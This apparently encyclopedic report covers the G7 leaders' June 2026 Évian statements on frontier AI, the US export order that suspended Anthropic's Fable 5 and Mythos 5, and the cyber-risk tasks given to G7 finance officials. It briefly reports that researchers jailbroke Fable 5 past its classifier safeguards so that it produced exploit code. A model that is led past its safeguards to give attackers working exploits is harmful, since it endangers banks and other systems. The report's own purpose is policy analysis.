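# The G7 leaders' June 2026 Évian pledge on closer cooperation over advanced AI

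## The Évian summit, the G7 and the dispute over American AI models

On 17 June 2026 the leaders of the G7, meeting in the French town of Évian-les-Bains, promised closer cooperation over the most advanced AI models in a short passage of a statement on economic growth. The same day they had lunch with the heads of about a dozen AI companies. Five days earlier the United States had barred foreigners, including those in the other G7 countries, from using two new models made by the American company Anthropic.

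### How the G7 works

The G7 is an informal group of seven countries: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. France initiated the group in 1975 in response to the first oil crisis, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *G7* (2026). It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and nobody can penalise a member for ignoring what its leader agreed to. A text that all the leaders adopt binds them politically but not legally.

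The G7 presidency rotates among the members each calendar year. The country that holds it sets the group's priorities and coordinates exchanges between members, according to the French G7 Presidency's *Présidence française du G7* (2026). France has held the presidency since 1 January 2026 and hands it to the United States for 2027, so the government that imposed the June restrictions will soon set the G7's priorities.

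Most of the drafting happens before the leaders arrive. Each leader's personal representative, known as a sherpa, spends months on the texts with other negotiators. Ministers for finance, digital affairs and foreign affairs also meet through the year, and groups of experts work between those meetings. Ministers can therefore continue working on a subject after the summit. The French Foreign Ministry, for instance, planned a meeting in Marseille in November to review the expert groups' work on foreign affairs.

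A text becomes a leaders' statement if every member accepts it. Otherwise, the host can publish a summary in its own name, which the others need not have adopted. Canada did this in 2025 after US President Donald Trump left the summit early (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026, *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian*). At his closing press conference for the Évian summit, French President Emmanuel Macron listed nine statements and said the leaders had adopted all of them unanimously (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). None is mainly about AI. The passage on frontier models is in the statement on growth, and a separate statement on protecting minors online also covers chatbots.

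### Frontier models and the fear of cyberattacks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026, governments worried mainly about these models' ability to read and write computer code. Most software contains vulnerabilities, flaws that can let an attacker in, and a model that reads code well can find them quickly. Defenders can then repair the flaws, but attackers can use them to write exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw before anyone repairs it.

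Anthropic's Mythos models made this worry urgent. Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company offers it for defence, but The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that cybersecurity specialists think it could also greatly strengthen attacks on banks, whose systems it is supposed to help protect.

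John Kirton of the G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that follows the summits, wrote on the eve of the lunch that Mythos had shocked every G7 leader by showing how vulnerable their military, government and private systems were (Kirton 2026, *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*). He quotes no leader saying so, but the leaders did give the G7's financial cyber experts a task connected with frontier models, which fits his account.

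### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was meant for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and block requests that look dangerous. Getting round such safeguards is called jailbreaking.

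Researchers at Amazon found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report. Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June.

The restriction came in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, and relied on export controls, the national rules that restrict the supply of goods, software or technology to foreigners. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and its report appeared in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic would need a licence before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to two of its AI models, and risked civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not say why the restriction was necessary.

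The US government banned foreigners from using the models, which led Anthropic to withdraw them worldwide. Press accounts conflict because some describe the ban and others the withdrawal. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered only foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign staff. Bloomberg reported that the government's letter had the same scope. S&P Global's (2026) report on the July congressional testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, also described a licence requirement for any foreign person. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once, so the company switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its other models stayed available.

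The order was legally unusual. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which it can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The order, however, applied to foreigners from every country. The regulations exclude people lawfully resident in the United States from that category but include organisations incorporated abroad, so a bank in Frankfurt or Toronto needed the same permission as one in Shanghai.

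The essay in the Harvard Law Review also questions whether access to a model is an export. Fable's users send questions and get answers, but never receive the model itself. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on large numbers of those answers, a practice called distillation. The essay responds that the same regulations do not treat giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as a release, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer it. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. Kessler told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global reported.

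Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. It said it had heard only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It later tried the task from the Amazon report on other models. Every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published a detailed case of its own. But several of the models tested were available to the public, so others could repeat the test.

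The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, according to the letter cited in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

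In return, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before. It had also promised the US government expanded early access to future models for testing. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the international members of Glasswing.

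Both models were still off when the leaders met, and the allies did not know for how long. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) the day before the lunch that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said on the way to France that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). After the lunch, Macron said it was good that American officials now saw frontier models as potentially dangerous, but he called their reaction "strictly nationalist" (WGAU Radio, *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI*, 2026).

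### The working lunch

The lunch was the last session of the summit. Its official theme was "Ensuring a safe, fast and efficient deployment of artificial intelligence", and the G7 Research Group's *Program for the 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (2026) scheduled the lunch for 12:30 pm. It started late, at 1:55 pm, and lasted about 110 minutes, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026).

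Growth had its own session at nine that morning. The written pledge on AI is part of the growth statement, which officials had been preparing beforehand. No joint text is known to have come out of the lunch conversation.

Macron said that all the G7 leaders attended the lunch, along with the leaders of the partner countries France had invited to the summit: Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* reported that Trump brought Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick. Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic, was at the same lunch as the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei sat next to Macron, and Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

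Reports of the number of executives range from 11 to "more than a dozen". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026) noted that Macron's office had released a guest list before the summit. The version Reuters published on 12 June, available on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext, has 11 names and is labelled "non-exhaustive". It omits Uljan Sharka, head of the Italian company Domyn, who was there according to the Associated Press report that WGAU Radio ran after the lunch. Adding Sharka makes 12, which matches the number of invitations reported by The National and is consistent with Macron's "around a dozen".

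| Company | Country | Executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Sam Altman |
| Anthropic | United States | Dario Amodei |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom (American-owned) | Demis Hassabis |
| Meta | United States | Alexandr Wang |
| Salesforce | United States | Marc Benioff |
| Mistral AI | France | Arthur Mensch |
| Cohere | Canada | Aidan Gomez |
| Black Forest Labs | Germany | Robin Rombach |
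| Synthesia | United Kingdom | Victor Riparbelli |
| Domyn | Italy | Uljan Sharka |
| Sakana AI | Japan | Ren Ito |
| Sarvam AI | India | Pratyush Kumar (Vivek Raghavan in The National's report) |

France had made sure that every G7 country had a company taking part. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, takes this as a sign that the members other than the United States want their own AI industries and regard dependence on it as a liability. But the 12 companies differed greatly in size. Only a few make frontier models, and the governments' worries about access concerned the American ones.

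The press could not attend, so accounts of the discussion come from participants and official summaries. Mensch told Politico that Anthropic's shutdown "wasn't addressed head-on" (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026); people talked instead about how much countries' supply chains depend on one another. China came up several times, according to notes one participant shared with Politico. European leaders wanted access to the American models. Axios' *New global order* reports that Altman called for an international forum to set standards for testing, while Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Trump said afterwards that the talks with Anthropic were "going fine".

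By Kirton's count, Évian was the second summit at which leaders met private companies in a formal session of the summit itself. The first was also in France, at Deauville in 2011, when President Nicolas Sarkozy hosted internet executives at what was then the G8, which included Russia. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls the Évian invitation to company heads unprecedented, which is true for the AI companies. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had never before attended the same G7 summit, as Behram (2026) notes in *The Company They Keep*.

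Businesses normally lobby G7 leaders through the official Business 7, which makes recommendations on a broad range of subjects. At Évian, the leaders heard from individual firms about one technology, in which Kirton judged none of the leaders to be expert. Many leaders also met Altman separately and, Axios reported, repeatedly told him that their countries wanted the AI companies to be dependable partners. Altman said at the lunch that OpenAI respected the sovereignty of the democracies in the room, but that it was an American company and American law would govern it.

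## What the leaders' texts say about AI, clause by clause

The leaders' pledge on frontier AI takes up three sentences (106 words) of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*, which is about 1,300 words long. It comes at the end of a section on the global economy that deals mostly with energy, supply chains and trade. A fourth sentence in the same paragraph is about quantum technologies.

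In each of the three sentences, the leaders ask or encourage others to act but promise no action on AI themselves.

### The passage on frontier models

| Verb | Who should act | Task | Qualifier | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ask" | Finance ministers and central bank governors | "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI | Together with financial supervisors, global financial institutions and tech companies | None |
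| "ask" | The G7 Cyber Expert Group | Share more information and identify best practices | "as appropriate" | None |
| "encourage" | Cybersecurity agencies and "relevant institutions" | Have further dialogue | In existing G7 groups | None |

The leaders give the rapid progress of frontier models as their reason for turning to the finance ministers and central bank governors, but the task covers opportunities and risks from AI of any kind, "including in the financial sector", as well as productivity and labour markets. The leaders ask them only to "further discuss" these topics, which implies that discussions had already started. They did not ask for a report, a recommendation or a decision, so a single meeting with AI on the agenda would arguably satisfy the request.

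The leaders want the ministers to work with financial supervisors (the agencies that oversee banks and markets) and with representatives of global financial institutions and tech companies. This gives the companies that make the models a place in the G7's financial discussions but does not oblige them to do anything.

The Cyber Expert Group consists of cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors. The leaders ask it to "enhance information sharing" but do not specify what information, or who should share it with whom. A supervisor could meet this request by warning its counterparts about a flaw in widely used banking software or by circulating a slide presentation. The leaders also ask the group to identify best practices, but they do not require anyone to adopt them.

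The words "as appropriate" apply to both tasks and let the group decide how far to go. That discretion is defensible, because details of an unpatched vulnerability are dangerous if they leak, and some governments will have learned of flaws through their intelligence services. But the phrase also makes it practically impossible to show that the group has done too little.

The sentence on cybersecurity agencies has the weakest verb and does not mention AI. Only its position, directly after two sentences on AI, indicates that the dialogue should be about AI. The leaders also confined the dialogue to existing G7 groups, although they created new bodies for other subjects. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, counts three new bodies for officials, two on drug trafficking through ports and one on critical minerals.

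In several other Évian texts the leaders "task" their ministers, which sounds firmer than "ask". But "ask" may be the correct verb here, because G7 governments generally cannot give their central banks orders. The verb also matters less than what follows it. In the call on protecting minors, the leaders again only "ask" their ministers to act, but give them a date.

The quantum sentence is also vague, but in it the leaders describe their own efforts. They intend to keep preparing the financial system for quantum technologies and "remain committed" to securing quantum supply chains. They also refer to a report by a working group of G7 central banks, which gives some idea of what the preparation involves. They refer to no earlier work in the AI sentences.

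The G7 Research Group graded the summit the day after it ended and gave the AI passage a B. *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) compares the leaders' words with goals that the group's analysts had written beforehand. The goal for AI was a commitment to stronger international cooperation on assessing, evaluating and mitigating AI risks. The analysts matched it with the request to finance ministers and the line on cybersecurity agencies, neither of which mentions evaluation or mitigation. They also matched the request to finance ministers with a goal on retraining workers, for a C−, although the request does not mention training. The grades therefore indicate that the leaders touched on a subject, but they are a poor guide to how much the leaders promised.

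### What the passage leaves out

The passage's most obvious omission is access to models. It does not mention the American order, which was still keeping Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from users in all the other G7 countries on the day the leaders adopted the statement. It also does not mention the conditions under which one member might supply models to another.

In the growth statement, the leaders call on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions". This appears to refer to energy and other commodities rather than to the US order. The call directly follows a sentence on markets for those goods, in a paragraph about the conflict in the Middle East, the Strait of Hormuz and the supply of energy and fertilisers. The United States also adopted the statement, and is unlikely to have accepted "arbitrary" as a description of its own order.

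The other line is in the G7's declaration on critical minerals, the metals and other raw materials that industries such as electronics depend on. The leaders commit to working with one another and with partners to "coordinate on policy measures for technology control". The sentence is about keeping the industries that process and use minerals competitive, and the declaration does not mention AI. An ally that wanted a warning before the next American order could reasonably cite this commitment, since export controls on AI models are a form of technology control, but it would be stretching the text.

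The passage also does not mention testing. The leaders do not ask developers to test models before release, let governments test them, or publish the results. They also do not ask anyone to write common standards for such tests, although Altman and Hassabis both argued for international work on standards at the lunch that day.

The risks the leaders name are economic. They mention the financial sector, productivity and labour markets, and the request to the cyber experts implies a concern about cyberattacks. They do not mention loss of control, the possibility that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Finance ministers could raise loss of control under the broad phrase "potential risks", but they are not the obvious people to do so.

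None of the nine Évian texts mentions the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on advanced AI, which since 2023 has produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers. Kirton counts 70 commitments on AI and quantum technology from the previous year's summit in Kananaskis, Canada, and finds that the Évian leaders neither built on them nor reaffirmed them.

The leaders' texts did not address AI's electricity use. The Research Group's analysts had set two goals on energy for AI and data centres, and van Nieuwstadt and Goheen record an F for both because the analysts found no matching language in any of the texts.

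Finally, the passage mentions no funding or dates. The leaders did give funding figures in the G7's call on the Ebola outbreak in central Africa, where they list more than $370 million that the United States had already deployed, up to $500 million more that it had promised for the Ebola response, and €493 million in support from the European Union.

Kirton attributes the thin AI passage to the American position. The United States is firmly ahead of the other members in AI and, in his account, was still deciding its view of common G7 rules after the shock of Mythos. The other leaders could not commit the group to anything while its most important member was undecided. This is an outside scholar's interpretation, and no negotiator has confirmed it publicly, but it fits the timing. The order against Anthropic was five days old, and officials had been preparing the growth statement since before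 the order.

### How a firm commitment would have looked

The leaders used firmer wording on other subjects at the same summit. In the G7's *Leaders' Declaration on the Fight Against Drug Trafficking* (2026), they announced a network linking the main ports of G7 members and their partners, and tasked their "relevant Ministers to implement the Network by November 2026." They also gave ministers until November to produce an action plan against criminals who infiltrate public and private institutions.

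In the declaration on critical minerals, the leaders aim to reduce their dependence on any single supplier outside the G7 and its partners to under 60 per cent by 2030 for rare earths and permanent magnets. They gave ministers until the end of 2026 to set a target for other critical minerals. They also established an alliance to coordinate the work, with its terms set out in an annex.

Here is how the request to the Cyber Expert Group might have read in the same style. The wording is invented:

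> We task the G7 Cyber Expert Group to set up, by November 2026, a channel through which members warn one another within 72 hours of serious vulnerabilities that frontier models find in financial software, and to report to finance ministers by the end of the year on how members have used it.

The actual request and the invented one cover the same subject, and neither would be legally binding. But under the invented version, a journalist could ask in December whether the channel existed, how many warnings had gone through it and whether they had arrived on time. A government that had kept a serious flaw to itself would have broken the promise in that version. Under the actual wording, the same government could say that sharing the information had not been appropriate.

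A government might understandably refuse the invented version, because it would have to reveal flaws that its own agencies might want to exploit and trust the six other countries and the EU to keep them secret until they were fixed. Most of that burden would have fallen on the United States, where the leading developers are.

The AI passage has no deadline, which is typical of the summit's commitments. Kirton counted 172 commitments in the nine texts and found a precise deadline in only eight, five of which fell within a year. Even the minerals alliance is expressly "non-binding". Still, Trump and the other leaders accepted dates and numbers on some subjects, as with the ports network and the minerals target.

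Such counts depend heavily on what the person counting considers a commitment. Kirton's first version of the assessment, published the day after the summit, listed 182 commitments in the nine texts, with 21 in the growth statement and 14 in the call on minors. By the end of July these figures were 172, 16 and 10, although the texts had not changed.

In the later version, Kirton also concluded that the leaders had made no commitments on AI beyond those on the safety of minors. This reading is strict because he defines a commitment as something precise and politically binding that leaders undertake for the future. A request that ministers keep talking hardly qualifies, but it does give those ministers, who work for most of the nine leaders making it, a reason to put frontier models on their agendas.

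### Why press reports seemed to conflict

On the last day of the summit, two news agencies gave accounts of the result that seem to conflict. Reuters reported that the leaders had pledged in a joint statement to coordinate more closely on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI (techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), also published on iTnews). The German agency DPA reported that the leaders had discussed access to AI but "did not agree on a joint declaration" (DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026)).

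Reuters and DPA were both right, because they were describing different things. Reuters meant the passage in the growth statement. DPA meant the discussion of access to the most advanced models, in which leaders explored common principles for making sure that countries could benefit from the technology but produced no text. DPA knew that the summit had produced joint statements on other matters, since another of its stories that day, Newswav's *Macron hails France's G7 summit as 'moment of unity'*, mentioned all nine.

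The leaders adopted a passage on AI within a wider statement rather than a separate declaration. Reuters reported that they pledged to coordinate on AI but were only discussing the "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models.

The leaders asked ministers and central bankers to discuss how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The text mentions regulators only as people the ministers should coordinate with, and it gives cybersecurity experts the separate job of sharing information and identifying good practice. Reuters made the passage sound firmer by reporting that the leaders were giving finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity specialists the job of assessing the models' economic and financial effects. Anyone who knew the pledge only from the news would probably expect a study, which the leaders did not ask for.

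At his closing press conference after the lunch, Macron, speaking as host, said the leaders had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would cooperate over AI and set common standards. He said ministers would meet in September to finalise the work. The platform is not in any of the nine texts he had just listed, so the other leaders had not committed to it in writing.

### The call on protecting minors

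The second text that deals substantially with AI is the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), also dated 17 June. It concerns the online safety of everyone under 18, mostly on social media and other online services. Macron had put the subject on the agenda months before the dispute over Anthropic.

One paragraph deals with conversational AI (chatbots). The leaders accept that chatbots offer opportunities for education and innovation, but also recognise that they can harm young people's well-being and safety. They call it "important" for providers to build in protective settings "in a timely manner" and have them on by default. These should include parental controls and age assurance, which means checking or estimating a user's age.

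This is more concrete than anything in the growth statement, because a reader can check whether a chatbot has parental controls and whether they are on for a 14-year-old. But the leaders do not require providers to act, and they set no deadline beyond the word "timely". Whether a company must do any of it depends on national law.

A second paragraph is about telling real material from synthetic material, such as AI-generated images and recordings. The leaders support the industry's continuing efforts to make its technical methods for this more reliable and, "when feasible", compatible with one another. They encourage governments and companies to keep talking, but they do not choose a method or ask companies to agree on one.

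The firmest words on AI in any of the Évian texts concern sexual abuse. The leaders "remain strongly committed" to prohibiting the making, manipulation or distribution of child sexual abuse material, and to prohibiting crimes involving intimate images shared or fabricated without consent, including deepfakes. They say digital service providers "must" detect and remove such content effectively. In both the Japanese version and the one on the Canadian prime minister's website, they call this prohibition a "non-negotiable principle" in the development and deployment of AI systems.

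Even here the leaders left room for differences between countries, since the prohibition is to follow "national circumstances and legal frameworks". The word "remain" also shows that they were restating a position. Still, they told companies what they must do about a harm that every government already condemns, while they gave companies no instructions on frontier models, which had just divided the G7.

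The call also contains the only AI-related request with a deadline. The leaders welcome the common principles on protecting minors that the G7's digital ministers had already adopted, and ask the ministers to meet regularly and assess the progress of "this work" by the end of 2026. "This work" most naturally refers to the principles, which the leaders mention in the same sentence, but the ministers could also take it to include the research and evaluation discussed just before.

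The deadline is for an assessment, and the leaders gave no measure of success, so ministers could meet it by concluding that progress had been slow. It still requires a specific action by a specific date, which the growth statement does not require of anyone who works on frontier models.

### A quotation that lost its ending

One sentence in the call on minors has led people to misunderstand what the G7 agreed on AI in general. The sentence says that data sharing, "impartial evaluations", and common standards for methods of assessing AI models and algorithms would help researchers and policymakers.

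Raphaël Bitter's July commentary for the G7 Research Group quotes these words as something the leaders "unanimously agreed to", under the heading of cooperation on AI. It then immediately quotes the growth statement's request to the Cyber Expert Group. A reader would naturally conclude that both quotations come from one agreement on frontier models, and that the G7 had endorsed common standards for testing those models.

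The quotation leaves out the end of the sentence, which gives the purpose of the data, evaluations and standards as "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". The whole paragraph is about research into how digital services and AI affect children and young people. It would cover a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm in teenagers, but not a test of whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems.

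The verb also changed. In the original, the leaders state as fact that scientific knowledge and policymaking "benefit" from these things. Soon afterwards, they promise to work with others to support "this research and evaluations" of AI's effects on minors, but they don't specify who would carry out the evaluations, on which products, or by when. They did not agree to adopt common standards, even for these evaluations.

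Nothing the leaders adopted jointly commits them to common standards for testing frontier models. The mistake matters because common testing standards were among the main topics discussed at the lunch. If the leaders had unanimously endorsed them for all AI models, they would have settled the principle at Évian and left only the details to later meetings.

It also affects Bitter's overall verdict. Bitter reports that digital commitments fell from 47% of the total at Kananaskis to a smaller share at Évian, but argues that their substance more than made up for the decline. The AI executives' presence at the lunch remains part of that argument, but the supposed agreement on evaluations and standards was the most substantial item of cooperation Bitter quoted from a leaders' text. Kirton, writing two weeks later for the same research group, found no AI commitments outside the safety of minors,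 which is much closer to the wording of the leaders' texts.

### The other seven texts and the partners' support

The remaining texts add little. The G7's call on the fight against cancer has three lines on AI, all about its medical uses and unrelated to the dispute over frontier models. The leaders intend to work towards combining large sets of medical data with the help of AI, bringing scientific advances into treatment faster through AI and other technologies, and using AI responsibly in early detection, clinical decisions and palliative care.

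The leaders' other texts usually make only a passing reference to something digital. In the G7 (2026) statement on geopolitical issues, which covers Ukraine, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific, the leaders mention North Korea's cybercrimes and cryptocurrency thefts, but not the possibility that governments or criminals might use frontier models in such attacks. The G7's *Leaders' Declaration on Mutually Beneficial International Partnerships* (2026) includes a line on resilient digital infrastructure in developing countries. In the G7's *Leaders' Declaration on Tackling Migrant Smuggling* (2026), the leaders recall their plan to work with online platforms on removing smugglers' content, but do not mention AI.

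Eight of the nine texts also name partner countries that support them. Each of the eight ends with a line describing it as the outcome of discussion between the members, who benefited from exchanges with others. A partner government that supports a text is therefore content to be associated with it but is not a joint author.

| Leaders' text | What it contains on AI | Partners that support it |
|---|---|---|
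| Growth | The three sentences on frontier models and AI risks | Egypt, Kenya, South Korea |
| Safer digital space for minors | Chatbots, synthetic content, deepfakes, research on effects on minors | Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya, South Korea |
| Cancer | Use of AI in data, research and care | Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya, South Korea |
| Ebola | Nothing | Egypt, India, Kenya, South Korea |
| International partnerships | Nothing | Kenya, South Korea |
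| Migrant smuggling | Nothing | Kenya, South Korea |
| Drug trafficking | Nothing | Brazil, South Korea (and Kenya, in Canada's copy) |
| Critical minerals | Nothing by name; one line on technology control | Australia |
| Geopolitical issues | Nothing | None named |

The official copies of the G7 declaration on drug trafficking list different supporters. The copy on the German government's website lists Brazil and South Korea, while the one on the Canadian prime minister's website also lists Kenya. Kirton's count is based on the shorter list.

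All five partner countries at the lunch support the call on minors, but only three support the growth statement, which contains the passage on frontier models. Brazil and India are not among its supporters, though an executive from the Indian company Sarvam AI was on the guest list for the lunch.

Brazil and India are not known to have said why they did not join the statement, but the AI passage is an unlikely reason. It consists of three mild sentences in a text that also covers exchange rates, reform of the World Trade Organization and the imbalances between countries with large trade surpluses and those with large deficits. The leaders also criticise "non-market policies and practices", which many readers would take to refer mainly to China. Brazil and India might have preferred to avoid that criticism because they belong with China to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, though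 Egypt is also a member and supports the statement.

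## The task given to finance ministries, central banks and cyber experts

The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors were already doing most of what the leaders asked of them in June 2026. They had met in Paris on 18 and 19 May and set out their work on AI in the G7 *Finance Ministers' and Central Bank Governors' communiqué* (2026).

| Subject | Ministers and governors in May | Leaders in June |
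|---|---|---|
| AI in the financial sector | Welcomed a discussion already under way among officials, supervisors and global financial institutions | Asked ministers and governors to discuss it further, with tech companies as well |
| Sharing information and identifying best practices on cyber risk | Reported that the Cyber Expert Group was making "additional efforts" | Asked the group to do both |
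| A map of AI's cybersecurity risks and opportunities | Reported that the group was working on one | Did not mention it |
| Productivity and jobs | Supported continued monitoring of how firms use AI | Added both to the topics for discussion |

The leaders' main addition was the tech companies, which was sensible because the companies know what their next models can do and bank supervisors mostly do not. But the leaders left out the map, which was the task most likely to produce a document that outsiders could read.

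The American order against Anthropic did not prompt these tasks. On 19 May, more than three weeks before the order, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told reporters that the G7 had agreed to exchange more information among experts and to work on best practices. She cited Mythos as the reason, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026).

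### Why the leaders turned to financial officials

Bank regulators had been worrying about Mythos since April. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that cybersecurity experts thought it would severely test the old software that many banks still depend on, and that officials at the International Monetary Fund's spring meeting in Washington issued a series of warnings. The Bank of England and representatives of the British financial industry replied that the sector was prepared.

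By mid-May the British authorities were more worried. The finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, warned that frontier models already had better cyber abilities than a skilled practitioner. The models also worked much faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost, according to the joint statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). The authorities told companies to plan for attacks that could threaten financial stability.

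Financial officials can also act on such warnings. Supervisors routinely inspect banks and can order them to repair weak systems, but most G7 governments have no comparable routine authority over AI developers. Banks are therefore a natural starting point for a leader who wants to respond to frontier models without passing a new law.

The choice was probably also easy for the United States to accept. Its Treasury jointly chairs the Cyber Expert Group, so American officials had helped shape the work before Trump endorsed it. The request concerned how banks defend themselves and put no new duty on American AI companies. No negotiator has publicly given this as the reason, but it would explain why the leaders could agree on cyber defence in the same week they were divided over access to the models.

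### How one flaw could reach many banks

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 40 banks in the G7 countries use the same program to send and receive payments. The software company that sells the program built it partly from open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. A security firm's AI model finds a flaw in that code that would let an outsider give the program commands.

The security firm tells the software company, which writes a patch (a correction to the program) and sends it to all 40 banks. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what changed. The banks then race to install the patch before someone writes an exploit.

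A bank might need 20 days to install a security patch. It has to test the patch first, because a faulty update could stop payments as effectively as an attack. If a skilled person needs 30 days to write a working exploit, the bank finishes with 10 days to spare. If an AI model can write one in a day, the bank is exposed for 19 days, even though it installs the patch just as fast.

In Paris, Katayama named Mythos and the coming models from OpenAI and Google, and stressed the need to apply patches promptly, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). A bank that cut its patching time from 20 days to five would still be exposed for four. Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI* reports that the British authorities therefore encouraged firms to use automated and AI-based defences that can respond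 about as fast as the attacks. If attackers use a model to find a flaw before anyone else does, there is no patch, and every bank is exposed until someone notices.

Because the banks share the program, the attackers can use one exploit against all of them. Suppose they break into five banks before anyone raises the alarm. The other 35 do not receive the payments they expected from those five, and some needed that money to make payments of their own. Several cut their connections to the five to protect themselves, which stops more payments. Customers do not know which banks are safe and start to withdraw their money.

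A mistake in some code has now become a shortage of cash at banks that are otherwise sound. A cybersecurity agency can help remove the attackers, but only a central bank can lend the banks as much money as they might need. The British authorities and EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) both highlighted this dependence on shared suppliers.

Information sharing would help most in the first hours of an attack. Suppose a bank in Toronto is attacked first and tells the Canadian authorities at nine in the morning. If they describe the attack to their counterparts by noon, banks in Frankfurt and Tokyo can look for the same signs and switch off the affected program that day. If the Canadians wait until they are certain of the cause, the other banks may be attacked before they receive the warning.

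Best practices would help with decisions that are hard to make well in an emergency. For instance, banks and supervisors could agree beforehand when to disconnect an infected bank and what it must prove before the others reconnect to it. The Cyber Expert Group published a framework on reconnection in 2025.

These measures limit the damage from an attack but don't address how developers release the models that make attacks easier. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, went further in August when he wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a larger group that includes China. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that coordinates financial regulation and that Canada wants to copy for AI. He called on authorities to support the safe and responsible release of models, and on financial institutions to make sure that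 they and their critical suppliers could withstand and recover from attacks (FSB, 2026).

Bailey's letter also described a market risk from AI, separate from cyberattacks. Investors are using more borrowed money in bond and equity markets while prices are high and optimism about AI is strong. If the optimism faded, these investors might have to sell quickly, and prices would fall further. The ministers and governors could discuss this risk under the leaders' broad request, but it is outside the Cyber Expert Group's work.

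### The Cyber Expert Group

The G7 Cyber Expert Group dates from 2015, and the US Treasury and the Bank of England chair it jointly. It advises the finance ministers and central bank governors, but it cannot make rules for banks and does not supervise AI companies.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's best-known papers are the "Fundamental Elements", short sets of principles on subjects such as testing a bank's defences. In December 2025 it added one on how authorities and firms should work together to respond to a cyber incident and recover from it, announced in the US Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Publishes Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response* (2025). Its papers outside the series include a January 2026 roadmap for banks and authorities on moving to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026) stated in the roadmap that it was not setting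 guidance or regulatory expectations.

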